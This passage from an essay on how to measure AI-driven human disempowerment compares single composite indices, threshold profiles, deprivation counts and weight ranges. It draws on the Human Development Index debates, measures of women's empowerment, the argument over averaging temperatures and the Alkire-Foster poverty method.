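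Rodríguez had already replied to earlier critics that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that nobody should read its trade-offs as the value of a life. He wrote that they only show that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion answers that he means only the value *the index* attaches to a year of life. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because a government that wants a higher score has a reason to act on the trade-offs, whatever the designers intended them to mean.

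The new formula left most countries in nearly the same order, because people in rich countries usually also have long lives and good schools. Rodríguez calculated that it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's, and he thought this left the general picture unchanged. But Ravallion replied in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that countries with low scores had lost a good deal, and that many of them were in that region. An index of disempowerment would be most useful for people with very little control left, and the formula matters most at such low scores.

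*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) also proposes an alternative index that would keep imperfect substitution but have more acceptable trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that indices of that kind have more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. Judging the rankings this way requires some idea of which countries are more developed. Hardly anyone has a settled view of which countries are more disempowered by AI, so mistakes in an index's ranking would be harder to notice.

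### When both measures can't be right

Comparing the three countries has so far raised the problem of how much each score should count. Some disagreements are about whether a score should count at all. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018) argues that anyone who measures empowerment has to make value judgments, and that averaging rival measures doesn't avoid them.

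They imagine a trained doctor who gives up her career because her husband forbids her to work. She says she is content because she genuinely wants to please him. She would score low on a survey of her opportunities and high on a survey of whether she acts on her own values. Averaging the two would make her "half empowered". But people who think empowerment requires the chance to try out different lives would say she has lost that chance entirely, and that her contentment doesn't partly make up for the loss.

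Another distinction, between direct and indirect freedom, bears more closely on AI assistants. Someone has *direct* freedom when she achieves her goals herself, and *indirect* freedom when others achieve them for her. Critics of indirect freedom say it makes people dependent and leaves them needing to please their helpers. Critics of direct freedom reply that nobody is self-reliant, and that insisting on self-reliance burdens people who need support. If an AI system runs a man's finances exactly as he would wish, critics of indirect freedom will think he has lost control and critics of direct freedom will think he has gained it, so averaging his scores for the two kinds of freedom would satisfy neither group.

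This argument is weaker against adding up domains. Most people who care about votes also accept that income gives people some control, so they disagree about weights, and a compromise between their weights at least makes sense. The argument applies fully within a domain, where people may disagree about, for example, whether a household on state payments has economic control. Scoring that household 0.5 might hide the disagreement before anyone combines the four domains.

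Gram and colleagues recommend that researchers choose one notion of empowerment as their main measure, explain why, and use the others to check how much the results depend on that choice. For the household, that would mean publishing one economic score based on income and another based on bargaining power, and reporting whether A still scored higher than B when the bargaining power score replaced the income score.

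### Leaving some pairs unranked

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Amartya Sen, the economist whose work on capabilities inspired the Human Development Index, defended rankings that leave some pairs unranked. He argued that the idea being measured may be ambiguous, in which case a complete ranking would misrepresent it. He added that even if a complete ranking is possible in principle, we can use the parts we are sure of without waiting to settle the rest.

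Sen's approach allows more comparisons than dominance does. Suppose two advisers both use a weighted mean, but one gives political control 1.5 times the weight of economic control and the other gives it three times the weight. They agree that B is ahead of A, because both ratios are above 4/3, so they can rank all three countries without agreeing on the weights. If a third adviser weights the two domains equally, the advisers can no longer rank A against B, but they still agree that C is last.

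One objection is that such a ranking may give no answer when a government needs one. If ministers have to choose between a policy that leads to A and one that leads to B, their choice will favour some weights over others. Sen could reply that the ministers should then defend those weights themselves, since a statistician has no special authority to choose them for everyone.

Sen nevertheless helped to create the Human Development Index. He later recalled that he had thought a single number too crude, but that Mahbub ul Haq, who launched the *Human Development Reports* in 1990, changed his mind. Haq wanted a figure as crude as gross national product that took more account of how people lived, because he thought politicians would keep looking at national product until they had another single number. Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute the index's popularity to its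 simplicity and its message that development is much more than economic growth.

This is a defence of the index as an open convention. Its designers need only claim that equal weights are easy to understand and better than ignoring schooling, not that a third is schooling's true weight. A disempowerment index could be useful in the same way if governments judged AI's effects by growth alone, since growth would look excellent in country A.

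It is easy to forget, however, that the weights are a convention. The Human Development Index still gave each of its three components a weight of one third after 20 years, and Ravallion finds it hard to believe that its designers got the weights right first time. He also quotes a warning from Eric Marlier and Anthony Atkinson that a composite index may conceal how someone has resolved "what is at heart a political problem". AI adds a further danger, because companies that sell AI systems would prefer weights that favoured income and would have the means to argue for them.

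### Averaging temperatures

People who defend a single index of disempowerment might point to global mean temperature. Scientists find it useful to average readings from deserts and ice sheets into one figure and track it over a century, even though that figure isn't the temperature of any particular place.

Essex, McKitrick and Andresen (2007) argue in *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* that even this average has no physical meaning. They distinguish extensive quantities, such as mass and energy, from intensive ones, such as temperature and pressure. Two identical bricks have twice the mass of one brick, but not twice the temperature. They argue that because a sum of temperatures has no physical meaning, neither does that sum divided by the number of readings. Physics therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of average to another, and different averages can show opposite trends.

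In their example, a glass of ice water at 2°C and a cup of coffee at 33°C stand in a room at 20°C. As both approach room temperature, their mean rises from 17.5°C to 20°C, but their root mean square (the square root of the average of the squares) falls from 23.4°C to 20°C. Whether the pair warms or cools overall therefore depends on which average is used.

The example depends on using Celsius, whose zero is the freezing point of water. *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* (2007), a reply on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, makes this point about the geometric mean, which needs temperatures in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. Using kelvins also removes the contradiction here. Calculated in kelvins and converted back to Celsius, all four averages that Essex and colleagues use start between about 16.7°C and 18.7°C and rise to 20°C. An average that gave enough extra weight to the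 hottest reading would still fall, so their general point holds, but they would need a more unusual average to show it.

Rabett Run's *Eli writes a letter (cont.)* (2007), a post on a pseudonymous blog, gives physical reasons for preferring the ordinary mean, weighted by mass, for averaging temperatures. It matches the result of mixing two liquids, it doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is, and for a uniform substance measured in kelvins it is proportional to total energy. RealClimate adds the statistical reason that carbon dioxide affects temperatures everywhere, while local weather raises some and lowers others, so averaging brings out the shared change. Scientists could use another indicator, such as sea level, as long as it responds to what they are testing for.

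The same statistical argument could support averaging the four domains. If AI reduced human control in all of them, and other influences affected each one separately, an average would show the common trend more clearly than any single score. But this assumes the domains move together, which the data don't yet show, and it treats differences between them as noise. When a government pays its citizens more and listens to them less, the gap between their economic and political scores results from the policy, and an average would hide it.

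Temperatures are also easier to combine than measures of disempowerment, because every thermometer reading is in the same unit and the choice of average is the only convention. For the four domains, researchers would have to choose an average and also decide how much a step on each scale should count. Two liquids that mix settle at a common temperature, which shows which average was right, but no similar process exists for checking an average of votes and incomes.

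Essex and colleagues accept that some comparisons don't depend on the average. For example, Miami in January is warmer than Toronto because its coldest reading is above Toronto's warmest. They also allow for a case of dominance, in which every place on the map warms, although they don't expect it to happen on Earth. We can't rank A against C by comparing the lowest score of one with the highest of the other, because their scores overlap (A's lowest is 0.3 and C's highest is 0.5), but A is ahead by dominance.

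### Three workable forms

The most cautious way to combine the measures is a profile with a threshold for each domain. A threshold could mark the point below which people would struggle to recover control by themselves. For politics, the test might be whether voters can still remove a government, and for the economy, whether a typical household could live for six months without income. Researchers would then report which thresholds a country had crossed, without having to weigh household savings against elections.

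A combined measure would still need an indicator in every domain. In *Measuring Women's Empowerment*, Moghadam and Senftova (2005) propose indicators for civil, political, social, economic and cultural life. They admit that the cultural part is difficult but include it, and suggest looking at women's access to cultural institutions and their part in running them. For AI, a rough cultural threshold might be whether people still decide what schools, broadcasters and museums present.

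The second form is a count of the domains in which a country has fallen below the threshold. Unlike a mean, a count doesn't need comparable units. Researchers can stretch or shift any scale without changing the count if they move its threshold too. The count still depends on where they set the threshold, which for simplicity is the same in all four domains here.

| Threshold | A: domains below | B: domains below | C: domains below |
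|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A never has fewer domains below the threshold than B, and C never has fewer than either. But a count loses a lot of information. At a threshold of 0.35, A and C tie, although A has more control in every domain. And if A's political score fell from 0.3 to 0.05, only the first number in A's column would rise.

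Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a counting method that starts with individual people or households, and the UNDP has used it since 2010 for its Multidimensional Poverty Index. Researchers set a threshold for each indicator and note the indicators on which a household falls short. They then add up the weights of those indicators and classify the household as poor if the total passes a second threshold, which was 30% in the 2010 index. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of indicators on which poor people are deprived.

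This method can show whether losses fall on the same people. Suppose that in each of two towns, half the residents have lost economic control and half have lost political control. In the first town the same half has lost both, and in the second nobody has lost more than one. The towns could have identical average scores in each domain. Suppose also that people count as disempowered if they fall below the threshold in at least two of the four domains. Then half of the first town is disempowered, and those residents have lost an average of two domains out of four. The first town therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the second scores 0.

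Counting losses across domains requires data on every domain for the same people, which no one has collected for AI. It also requires choosing weights, because counting each domain once gives them all equal weight. Ravallion objects that the poverty index treats a child's death as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. A count that gave the loss of free elections the same weight as the loss of local music would draw a similar objection.

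A third option is to publish an index with the range of scores it gives under all the weights people might reasonably defend. Suppose each domain must get between 10% and 40% of the total weight. The weighted mean then runs from 0.51 to 0.69 for A, from 0.56 to 0.59 for B and from 0.34 to 0.46 for C. C is last under all of these weights, and A's score depends far more on the weights than B's does.

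Designers of existing indices more often report how strongly the rankings correlate under different weights, but individual ranks can change a lot even when that correlation is high. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index correlated at 0.982 with a version that used another method, yet one country fell from about 50th place to 80th. In an older study of 20 social indicators, Luxembourg ranked anywhere from 3rd to 113th depending on the method, although Ravallion thinks one or two of the methods were implausible. He also notes that rankings are most robust when the components are closely correlated, which is when combining them is least useful.

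Ranges can make a comparison look less certain than it is. If all of A's scores rose by 0.01 next year, its new range would be 0.52 to 0.70, which overlaps almost entirely with the old one, even though people would have gained control under any weights. Researchers should therefore also publish the range of the *difference*. A's improvement is exactly 0.01 under any weights, while its lead over B ranges from −0.08 to 0.13. Researchers should also fix the permitted weights before they see the scores, because otherwise a government that preferred A to B could ask them to narrow the weights in A's favor.
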